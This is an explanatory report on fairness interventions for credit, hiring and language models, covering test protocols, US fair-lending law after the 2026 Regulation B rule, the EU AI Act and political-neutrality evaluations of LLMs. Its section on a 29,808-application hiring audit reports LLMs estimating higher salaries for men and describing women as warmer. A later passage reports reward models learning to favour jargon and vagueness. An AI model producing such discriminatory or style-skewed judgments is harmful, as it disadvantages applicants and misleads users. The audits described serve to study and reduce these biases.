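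Even on a single dataset, results can depend on how the data is split and prepared. *A comparative study of fairness enhancing interventions in machine learning* found that the methods it compared were sensitive to how researchers divided the data into training and test sets. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) cites several studies in which minor choices in preparing the data significantly changed the fairness results. A small advantage on one split of one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one repair works better than another.

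### A test protocol

An organisation can reduce these problems by testing in the following order:

1. **Set aside test data before the repair and leave it unchanged.** It should represent everyone the model will judge, including the kinds of people the organisation used to reject. Developers should use separate data to choose between repairs.
2. **Obtain more trustworthy labels for part of the test data.** These can come from blind rechecks or from outcomes that were missing before.
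3. **Repeat the training with several random seeds and data splits.** The report should give the range of results as well as the average.
4. **Measure disparity for each attribute and for combinations.** Small groups need confidence intervals.
5. **Count who gains and who loses within each group.** Equal rates do not show whether the model chose the right people.
6. **Keep testing after launch.** The people the model judges, and the way staff use it, may change.

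Trustworthy labels are usually the most expensive part of testing a repair, so an organisation comparing two models can start with the people on whom they disagree. Suppose a recruiter tests an original and a repaired model on 2,000 applicants, and the models give different answers for 150. Assessors recheck those 150 files without knowing what either model predicted, and agree with the repaired model 95 times and with the original 55 times. The repaired model is right about 40 more people, a gain of 2 percentage points in accuracy. The test statistic is 40 / √150 = 3.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The assessors should also recheck a random sample of the other files, because both models may make the same mistakes.

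*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) points out that in many fields true labels don't exist or are extremely hard to obtain. An organisation without them can still add known errors to a copy of its training data and check whether the repair removes them. This tests the repair against that kind of error, but it can't show whether the original labels contain such errors.

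Gains and losses within a group matter. Suppose 100 women apply for a job, and each of two repairs raises the number accepted from 30 to 40.

| | Original model | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women accepted | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Newly accepted | – | 10 | 25 |
| Newly rejected | – | 0 | 15 |
| Qualified women among those accepted | 24 | 31 | 22 |

Both repairs have the same effect on the gap between women and men, but after the second, the model accepts fewer qualified women than it did originally. Legast and colleagues left constrained training out of their experiments because it can lead a model to pick weaker members of a minority group over stronger ones. The recruiter should make the same table for men, to check that the gap didn't close merely because the model rejected more men.

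After launch, the organisation should regularly compare live results with the test results, because bias may persist, as it did in Amsterdam's welfare pilot. A lender also needs to keep approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. If the gap or the error rate moves outside the range seen in testing, developers should investigate the cause before repairing the model again, because the new problem may be a different kind of bias that the old repair could make worse.

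## Legal requirements and practice in lending

A lender cannot choose freely among these repairs, because the law limits how it may use the sensitive attribute. Two US federal laws forbid discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all kinds of credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other housing transactions. US courts and regulators distinguish two kinds of discrimination.

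Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A lender can do this openly, by deducting points from women's scores, or through a proxy, by rejecting certain postcodes to avoid an ethnic group.

Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without enough justification, whatever the lender intended. Earnest's use of school default rates, as the Massachusetts Attorney General's office described it, is an example. Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, warned that such a practice could be illegal unless the lender showed a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. For a lender with a credit model, this meant looking for a less discriminatory algorithm, a model that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity.

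The doctrines of disparate impact and disparate treatment can conflict. A lender needs to know which groups applicants belong to in order to find and reduce a disparate impact, but acting on that knowledge may be disparate treatment. For example, a lower cut-off score for Black applicants would narrow a gap in approval rates by treating applicants differently because of their race.

### Auditing, training and prediction

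The legal risk depends on when the lender uses the attribute, and the rules are strictest at prediction time. The US consumer finance regulator (CFPB) last revised them in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Its commentary allows a credit-scoring system to use age if the system does not count old age against an applicant, but allows no other protected characteristic as a variable. This rules out group cut-offs and quantile repair, which both depend on each new applicant's group.

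Auditing is easier to defend because measuring a gap does not change anyone's score. Regulation B lets lenders use otherwise restricted information to test themselves. Outside mortgage lending, they rarely know applicants' race. Many estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and where they live. The CFPB described the method in a 2014 paper, and lenders took this as a sign that they could use it. Errors in the estimates can distort the measured gap.

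The dispute is over the use of protected attributes in training. Reweighting, reductions and adversarial training all use them to build the model but not to score applicants. Franks and Miroshnikov write that ECOA prohibits direct use of protected attributes in training, yet their method uses them to calculate a penalty for disparity. They apparently distinguish giving the model the attribute as an input from using it to evaluate the model's results. Many lenders are more cautious and avoid both.

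### How US lenders test their models

Most of what outsiders know about these practices comes from *The Fair Lending Model*, for which Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. They spoke to nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and people discussing their employer's legal compliance may have left things out.

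Everyone who worked for a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. The team usually starts by rating each model's risk, which is highest for models that directly affect customers, such as those that approve loans or set prices. It then checks whether each feature has a sensible connection to repayment and whether it is closely correlated with a protected characteristic. Some firms sort features into green, yellow and red lists, where red features are banned and yellow ones need more analysis.

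Lenders also test the outcomes of their riskiest models. Common measures are the ratio of groups' approval rates, which the four-fifths rule also uses, and the difference between groups' average scores in standard deviations. One lender instead compared the model's predicted default rates for each group with historical default rates, and considered the model low risk if it did not widen the historical gap between groups. That test would miss any bias in the historical records.

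Practice varied widely beyond these basic steps. One lawyer's bank often skipped statistical testing if a model used ordinary credit data, because the bank was confident it could justify such a model. Testing of credit models mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics. An engineer said firms had little interest in testing for the others because regulators seemed satisfied.

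Many lenders also separate the people who build models from those who test them, and only the testers see demographic data. This keeps race out of the model, but it makes disparities hard to fix. One engineer said that developers whose model failed the test "would just be told to change the model", without seeing the analysis. Another firm gave developers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. The firm limited how often they could run it, because a developer who ran it 150 times could remove the disparity by trial and error, which the firm saw as an indirect use of demographic data.

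### A search for a less discriminatory model

When a model fails the test, most lenders in the study try drop-one analysis. For each feature, they retrain the model without it and measure the disparity again. The method is weak when many features each reveal a little about group membership. A few lenders build thousands of models with different features and settings, then choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that predict nearly as well as the best.

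Credit modellers often measure how well a model predicts default with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS. It is the largest gap, across all score cut-offs, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who score below the cut-off. Suppose a bank tests its models on 10,000 past borrowers, 1,000 of whom defaulted. Group a has 8,000 of the borrowers and group b has 2,000. Each model approves the 5,000 people with the highest scores, and we assume the largest gap occurs at that cut-off.

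The original model has a KS of 0.50. It rejects 95% of the defaulters and 45% of the repayers, so 50 defaulters get a loan. The bank then tries removing each feature in turn and builds 2,000 alternative models. The table shows the best result from drop-one analysis and three models from the wider search.

| Model | KS | Approved in group a | Approved in group b | Ratio of approval rates | Defaulters approved |
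|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 4,320 (54%) | 680 (34%) | 0.63 | 50 |
| Best drop-one | 0.497 | 4,280 (53.5%) | 720 (36%) | 0.67 | 53 |
| Alternative 1 | 0.490 | 4,200 (52.5%) | 800 (40%) | 0.76 | 59 |
| Alternative 2 | 0.480 | 4,120 (51.5%) | 880 (44%) | 0.85 | 68 |
| Alternative 3 | 0.400 | 4,040 (50.5%) | 960 (48%) | 0.95 | 140 |

The bank's choice of model depends on how much predictive performance it will give up. If it accepts no loss, it keeps the original model. If it accepts a loss of up to 1%, the KS must be at least 0.495, and the bank would choose the drop-one model. If it accepts up to 2%, it would choose Alternative 1, which approves 120 more people from group b, 120 fewer from group a, and nine more defaulters.

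Black and colleagues found that lenders usually set this tolerance case by case, and that some accepted no loss. One participant described modellers who rejected alternatives with a KS of 0.48 or 0.49 because the original had 0.50. Another had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. With 1,000 defaulters and 9,000 repayers, AUC is calculated over 9 million pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so that change amounts to nine pairs.

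Lenders can be less strict about model performance when fairness is not involved. A participant noted that some let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. If the bank in the example allowed a 5% decline, it would keep using the original model until its KS fell to 0.475. By that standard, Alternative 2 would also be acceptable.

The bank should confirm its choice on new data, because the best of 2,000 models may have scored highest partly by chance. In a sample of this size, a KS of 0.50 has a margin of error of about 0.017, although comparing two models on the same borrowers is more precise. The test also has selective labels, since it covers only people who received loans.

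A firm may search successfully for an alternative model and still not use it. In most firms in the study, the fair lending team gives advice and business executives decide whether to follow it. An executive may decide that nine more defaults cost too much and accept the legal risk of keeping the original model.

### Why supervision mattered more than lawsuits

Participants said that lenders did this work mainly because regulators examined them. Financial regulators can send examiners to a lender without any complaint, ask how it tested its models, and require it to correct problems, whereas the agency that enforces US employment law mostly waits for a worker to complain. One bank lawyer said the bank documented its searches more to avoid an unpleasant examination than from fear of being sued.

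Rejected applicants rarely see the model or other applicants' results, so they can't easily discover a disparity. Examiners can ask for both the model and the results. One participant, who saw no regular testing in insurance, doubted that firms there would test unless required to.

Examinations also encouraged paperwork, as some lenders wanted a search that would satisfy the regulator more than one that would find a better model. Regulators had never specified a metric or an acceptable loss of performance. Several participants wanted a number, but not having one gave some firms room to try better methods. One firm adopted generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, and an engineer found them far more effective than drop-one analysis.

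A system that depends on examiners' discretion can also end quickly. The CFPB announced in a memo, before it changed Regulation B, that it would no longer examine lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. According to Black and colleagues, this essentially ended its reviews of disparate impact.

### US law in late 2026

The CFPB published its new rule on 22 April 2026. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for an "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact. Lenders still may not design or apply neutral criteria as proxies with the intention of favouring or harming a group. The CFPB's summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, adds that lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which had allowed them to reserve some loans for disadvantaged groups. The full text applies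 this ban to programmes run by for-profit organisations.

The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog. Fair housing groups and two companies had sued in Washington, D.C., in May, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Both sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a separate challenge in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

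Courts may reject the CFPB's reading, because they have the final say on what ECOA means. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the law covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have held that it does, although the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed it without deciding. The agency gives these rulings little weight because the courts did not analyse the law's wording. Until a higher court settles the question, a private plaintiff can still argue that ECOA itself forbids disparate impact.

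Other laws still require lenders to pay attention to disparate impact. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers it, so mortgage lenders remain exposed to such claims. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that maintain strict anti-discrimination rules. A national lender that stopped testing because of the federal rule would therefore take a considerable legal risk.

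Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to check for disparities. The agency declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over the other laws. The new rule does not ban such audits.

### The EU's rules on training data

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the data more directly. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete.

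Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. This requirement addresses label bias and measurement bias more directly than either US doctrine does. A lender that trains on underwriters' decisions, for example, would have to explain why an approval is a good measure of ability to repay. But the Act does not require a neutrality constraint or set a maximum disparity.

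EU data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes an exception where a developer strictly needs such data to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The developer must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not among the specially protected categories, so developers do not need this exception to use them.

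The exception covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so it applies to model training, where many US lenders avoid using demographic data. It does not permit lenders to treat applicants differently by ethnicity in lending decisions, which other EU laws govern.

The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems such as credit scoring, until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed allowing developers and users of other AI systems to process sensitive data to correct bias. Lenders can find the date and conditions that apply to them in the current consolidated text.

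### Should the law require these tests?

Supporters of disparate-impact law argue that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. A developer may not know that a combination of features disadvantages one group, and may never find out without a duty to measure outcomes. The National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the plaintiffs in Washington, says that removing the doctrine increases the risk from lenders' policies and algorithms. The interviews support part of this argument, since participants repeatedly said that firms would not test without regulatory pressure. The interviews do not show how many wrongly rejected borrowers the tests helped.

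Opponents reply that lenders already have a financial reason to lend to anyone who will repay. Some told the CFPB that the threat of liability discourages new products and that examiners applied the doctrine inconsistently. But the profit motive protects applicants less than it seems to, because a lender never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. The complaint about inconsistency is stronger, because practice varied a lot and regulators provided little guidance.

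The most fundamental objection to disparate-impact liability is that adjusting a policy because of its effect on racial groups is itself racial discrimination. The CFPB argues that this liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which may violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It cites Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote that similar rules in employment law "place a racial thumb on the scales". Opponents of the new rule answered that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders balancing outcomes by race, and that applicants for credit do not compete for a fixed number of loans.

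That last point depends on whether the lender makes a fixed number of loans. The bank in the example above makes exactly 5,000, so each additional approval in group b displaces someone in group a. A lender without a fixed number can approve more people in group b without turning away anyone in group a.

The objection is also stronger against some repairs than others. Separate cut-offs apply a different rule to each race. A less discriminatory model applies one rule to everyone, but the lender chose that rule partly for its effect on groups. A lender would have reason to correct a feature that understates women's job stability even if it cared only about predicting repayment. If the law treated all three as discrimination, lenders would have to leave some known errors in place.

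## Neutrality constraints in language models

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text, whereas a credit model gives each applicant a score. The LLM first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of documents. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers.

Most of the constraints discussed so far don't apply directly to language models. Many questions have several good answers, so there is no single true label. Developers don't know who will use the model or for what, so they have no fixed population in which to compare groups, and no one can recheck billions of documents by hand.

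Group constraints become usable again when an organisation gives the model one specific task. An employer that asks an LLM whom to interview can compare interview rates between groups. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. But the model's developer cannot run such an audit in advance for every employer.

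### Swapping the name in the prompt

Developers can still test whether changing a person's name or group in the prompt changes the answer. Because an LLM may answer the same prompt differently each time, the constraint applies to probabilities:

P(answer = y | prompt with name a) = P(answer = y | prompt with name b) for every answer y.

This test needs no true label. It shares a weakness with the similar constraint for neural networks described earlier, because a model that ignores names passes even if it rejects everyone who attended a women's college.

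Random variation can look like bias. Suppose an employer submits 1,000 résumés twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and the recommendation changes for 100 of them. If it also changes for 80 when the employer repeats the prompt with the same name, most of the changes are noise. The direction of the changes is more informative. If 60 favour the man and 40 the woman, the test statistic is 20 / √100 = 2.0, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

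A model's answer should sometimes change when a person's group does. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audits LLMs that judge how urgently emergency patients need care. It excludes pregnancy and conditions such as prostate complaints, where swapping the patient's sex would make the case implausible. For other symptoms, sex may still be legitimate medical evidence. The audit also replaces one Black woman's name with another, "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", to show how much a new name matters when the group stays the same.

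Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as group membership. Short, artificial prompts can also mislead. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias failed once the prompts included realistic context, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

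### A hiring test with 29,808 applications

Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns, memberships, languages and a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five LLMs, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary for each applicant, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

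The average salary estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. On a salary of $60,000, that is about $590 to $1,690 a year.

Part of the gap came from the descriptive words. In another test on 300 résumés, the researchers gave men and women the same descriptions. A man's name, title and pronouns then raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter but only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the original gap. The "male" descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. An employer that removed only names and pronouns would therefore leave much of the gap in place, just as a lender can leave bias in place by deleting the sensitive attribute but keeping its proxies.

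By contrast, job lists tilted only slightly towards management for men, while recommendations described women as warmer and less assertive, largely repeating the descriptions in the résumés. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent across models. They are also harder to interpret, because four models asked to identify the applicant's group were correct at least 98.5% of the time for Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the time for White versions.

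Earlier studies differ even on which group benefits. One study reviewed by Keita and colleagues found that a GPT model scoring about 361,000 résumés favoured women and marked down Black men. Another found that LLMs favoured White over Hispanic applicants. The models Keita and colleagues tested themselves include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are several generations old, so the gaps may be a different size in current models.

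### Repairing the text

Auditors of a text corpus have to count patterns instead of checking every record. For example, they might count how often sentences refer to a nurse as "she" or "he". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes two repairs that could balance these counts. Filtering removes some of the text, while counterfactual augmentation adds copies with the group terms swapped.

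| Repair | Sentences with "she" | Sentences with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 |
| Filtering | 100 | 100 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In this example, filtering discards 80% of the sentences. Augmentation keeps them all but can create false ones, such as a man giving birth.

Both repairs impose a kind of statistical parity on the text. If nine in ten nurses are women, the original corpus was accurate, and a model trained on the repaired version may give a wrong answer about who works in nursing. The same model might judge nursing applicants more fairly, because their sex should not affect the decision. To measure a repair's effect on either task, a developer has to train the model with and without it, which is expensive for a large model.

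Recent evidence suggests that augmentation can change a model's behaviour, but it concerns writing style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers during training. An audit of their training data found that some stylistic features were more common in the answers people preferred, so a reward model could learn to favour the style itself. The researchers rewrote rejected answers to add a feature such as jargon or vagueness, then trained the reward models to keep preferring the answers people had chosen. This reduced the skew for all five features tested, most of all for jargon and vagueness. The result makes it plausible that swapping group terms would also work, but the experiment did not test that.

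Developers can also ask an LLM to write the additional text, but this risks passing on that model's biases. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) studied this risk for gender and cultural bias on ten tasks, using training data with five proportions of biased text. It found complex effects and proposed three remedies. Developers should therefore audit the added text as well as the original corpus.

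### Erasing a concept from the model

Like the networks described earlier, an LLM turns its input into representations, which are lists of numbers. Concept erasure changes these representations to remove information about an attribute such as sex. *LEACE*, a method from 2023, does this with a single formula instead of a long training process. It gives every group the same average representation while changing the representations as little as possible.

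The method guarantees that no linear classifier trained in the usual way can recover the attribute. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A linear classifier gives each person a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation plus a constant.
2. After erasure, men and women have the same average representation, so they also have the same average score, m.
3. Training minimises a convex loss. For such a loss, a group's average loss is never lower than it would be if everyone in the group scored the group's average.
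4. Giving everyone the score m is therefore at least as good, and a classifier that does so makes no use of the representation.

Two groups can have the same average score but different acceptance rates. In the covariance example, the model accepted 25% of the women and 75% of the men. Ordinary training would learn nothing from those scores, but someone who guessed "man" for every positive score would be right 75% of the time.

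*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that yes-or-no predictions made from the erased representation cannot reveal the attribute, under assumptions that exclude cases like the earlier example of maths and reading scores. Predictions with more than two categories can reveal it completely. In that example, both groups have the same average in each subject, so erasure changes nothing, but a linear classifier that sorts people into the four combinations of high and low scores reveals everyone's group.

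The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers either, and the later layers of an LLM are nonlinear. *LEACE* (2023) reports that nonlinear erasure methods designed against one type of classifier do not work well against others, a problem that adversarially trained representations share. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds only for the data used to calculate the erasure, so a linear classifier may do better than chance on new data.

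Even perfect erasure can leave information about the attribute among people who share some other trait. Suppose a hospital has 100 women (20 surgeons and 80 nurses) and 100 men (80 surgeons and 20 nurses). A repaired representation is a single flag that helps predict who is a surgeon.

| | Women flagged | Men flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 20 of 20 | 50 of 80 |
| Nurses | 30 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
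| Everyone | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The flag alone does not indicate a person's sex, but a surgeon without the flag must be a man. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this problem is unavoidable when the attribute and the task are related and the representation remains useful for the task. Statistical parity and equalized odds conflict for the same reason.

In the *LEACE* experiments, erasing information about parts of speech made language models much worse at predicting text, while erasing a comparable random part of their representations had little or no effect. This shows that the models relied on the erased information, but parts of speech are a much simpler concept than sex or ethnicity.

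### Political neutrality as a purchasing rule

The US government also requires the LLMs its agencies buy to be neutral between political viewpoints. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for these models. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan, and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

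The order's ban on intentional bias resembles the ban on disparate treatment in lending law, because it depends on what the developer meant to do. The order sets no numerical limit on how much a model's answers may favour one side.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. New contracts had to include the principles immediately, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must provide documents such as a summary of the model's training and risks, along with a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, and can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

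The rules have since become less strict for contracts with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. The GSA issued a standard contract clause for LLMs in the autumn. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final version drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

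The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The executive order still applies. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon gave its buyers contract templates for enforcing both principles and told them compliance is mandatory.

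### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure it

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a political version of the name-swap test. The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one for an essay defending Republican health policy and one for an essay defending Democratic health policy. Another LLM then checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused either request.

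Anthropic tested models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as similar. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini and GPT-5 ran without the standing instructions that the other models received, and such instructions can noticeably affect the results.

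Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample instead, the two agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar test. Some disagreements were about what even-handedness means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

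OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores individual answers for several kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and using emotional language that amplifies the user's slant. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, where lower means less biased, and GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its predecessors.

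OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed political bias, according to The Decoder. That figure covers all answers, most of which may have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political answers could be biased.

Both companies' figures date from late 2025 and describe models that have since been replaced. Anthropic still includes political even-handedness in its safety reports for later models.

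### Can neutrality between viewpoints be defined?

Critics of the federal rules doubt that a contract can define ideological content. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but says that "ideological" means different things to different people. She worries that officials could use the word to exclude vendors whose models produce content the officials dislike. The executive order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, calls the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

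Anthropic acknowledges that there is no accepted definition of political bias, but argues that a shared test would still be useful. A test can catch obvious failures, such as a model writing three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Stricter tests are harder to justify. Anthropic notes that almost any model would fail if its answers for both sides had to use words like "although" in exactly the same place.

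Even with a formal definition such as η-neutrality, someone would still have to decide which viewpoints to compare and how to rate the answers. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose nine of the ten good studies of a policy find that it reduced employment. One user asks for evidence that it raised employment, and another asks for evidence that it reduced employment. If the model gives both users equally strong cases, it misleads the first. Telling the first user that most of the evidence shows a decrease may lower the model's score for even-handedness but raise its score for truth-seeking.

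Anthropic asks its models for several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and for factual accuracy everywhere. Developers then have to judge which questions are settled, and people with different politics often disagree about that too.
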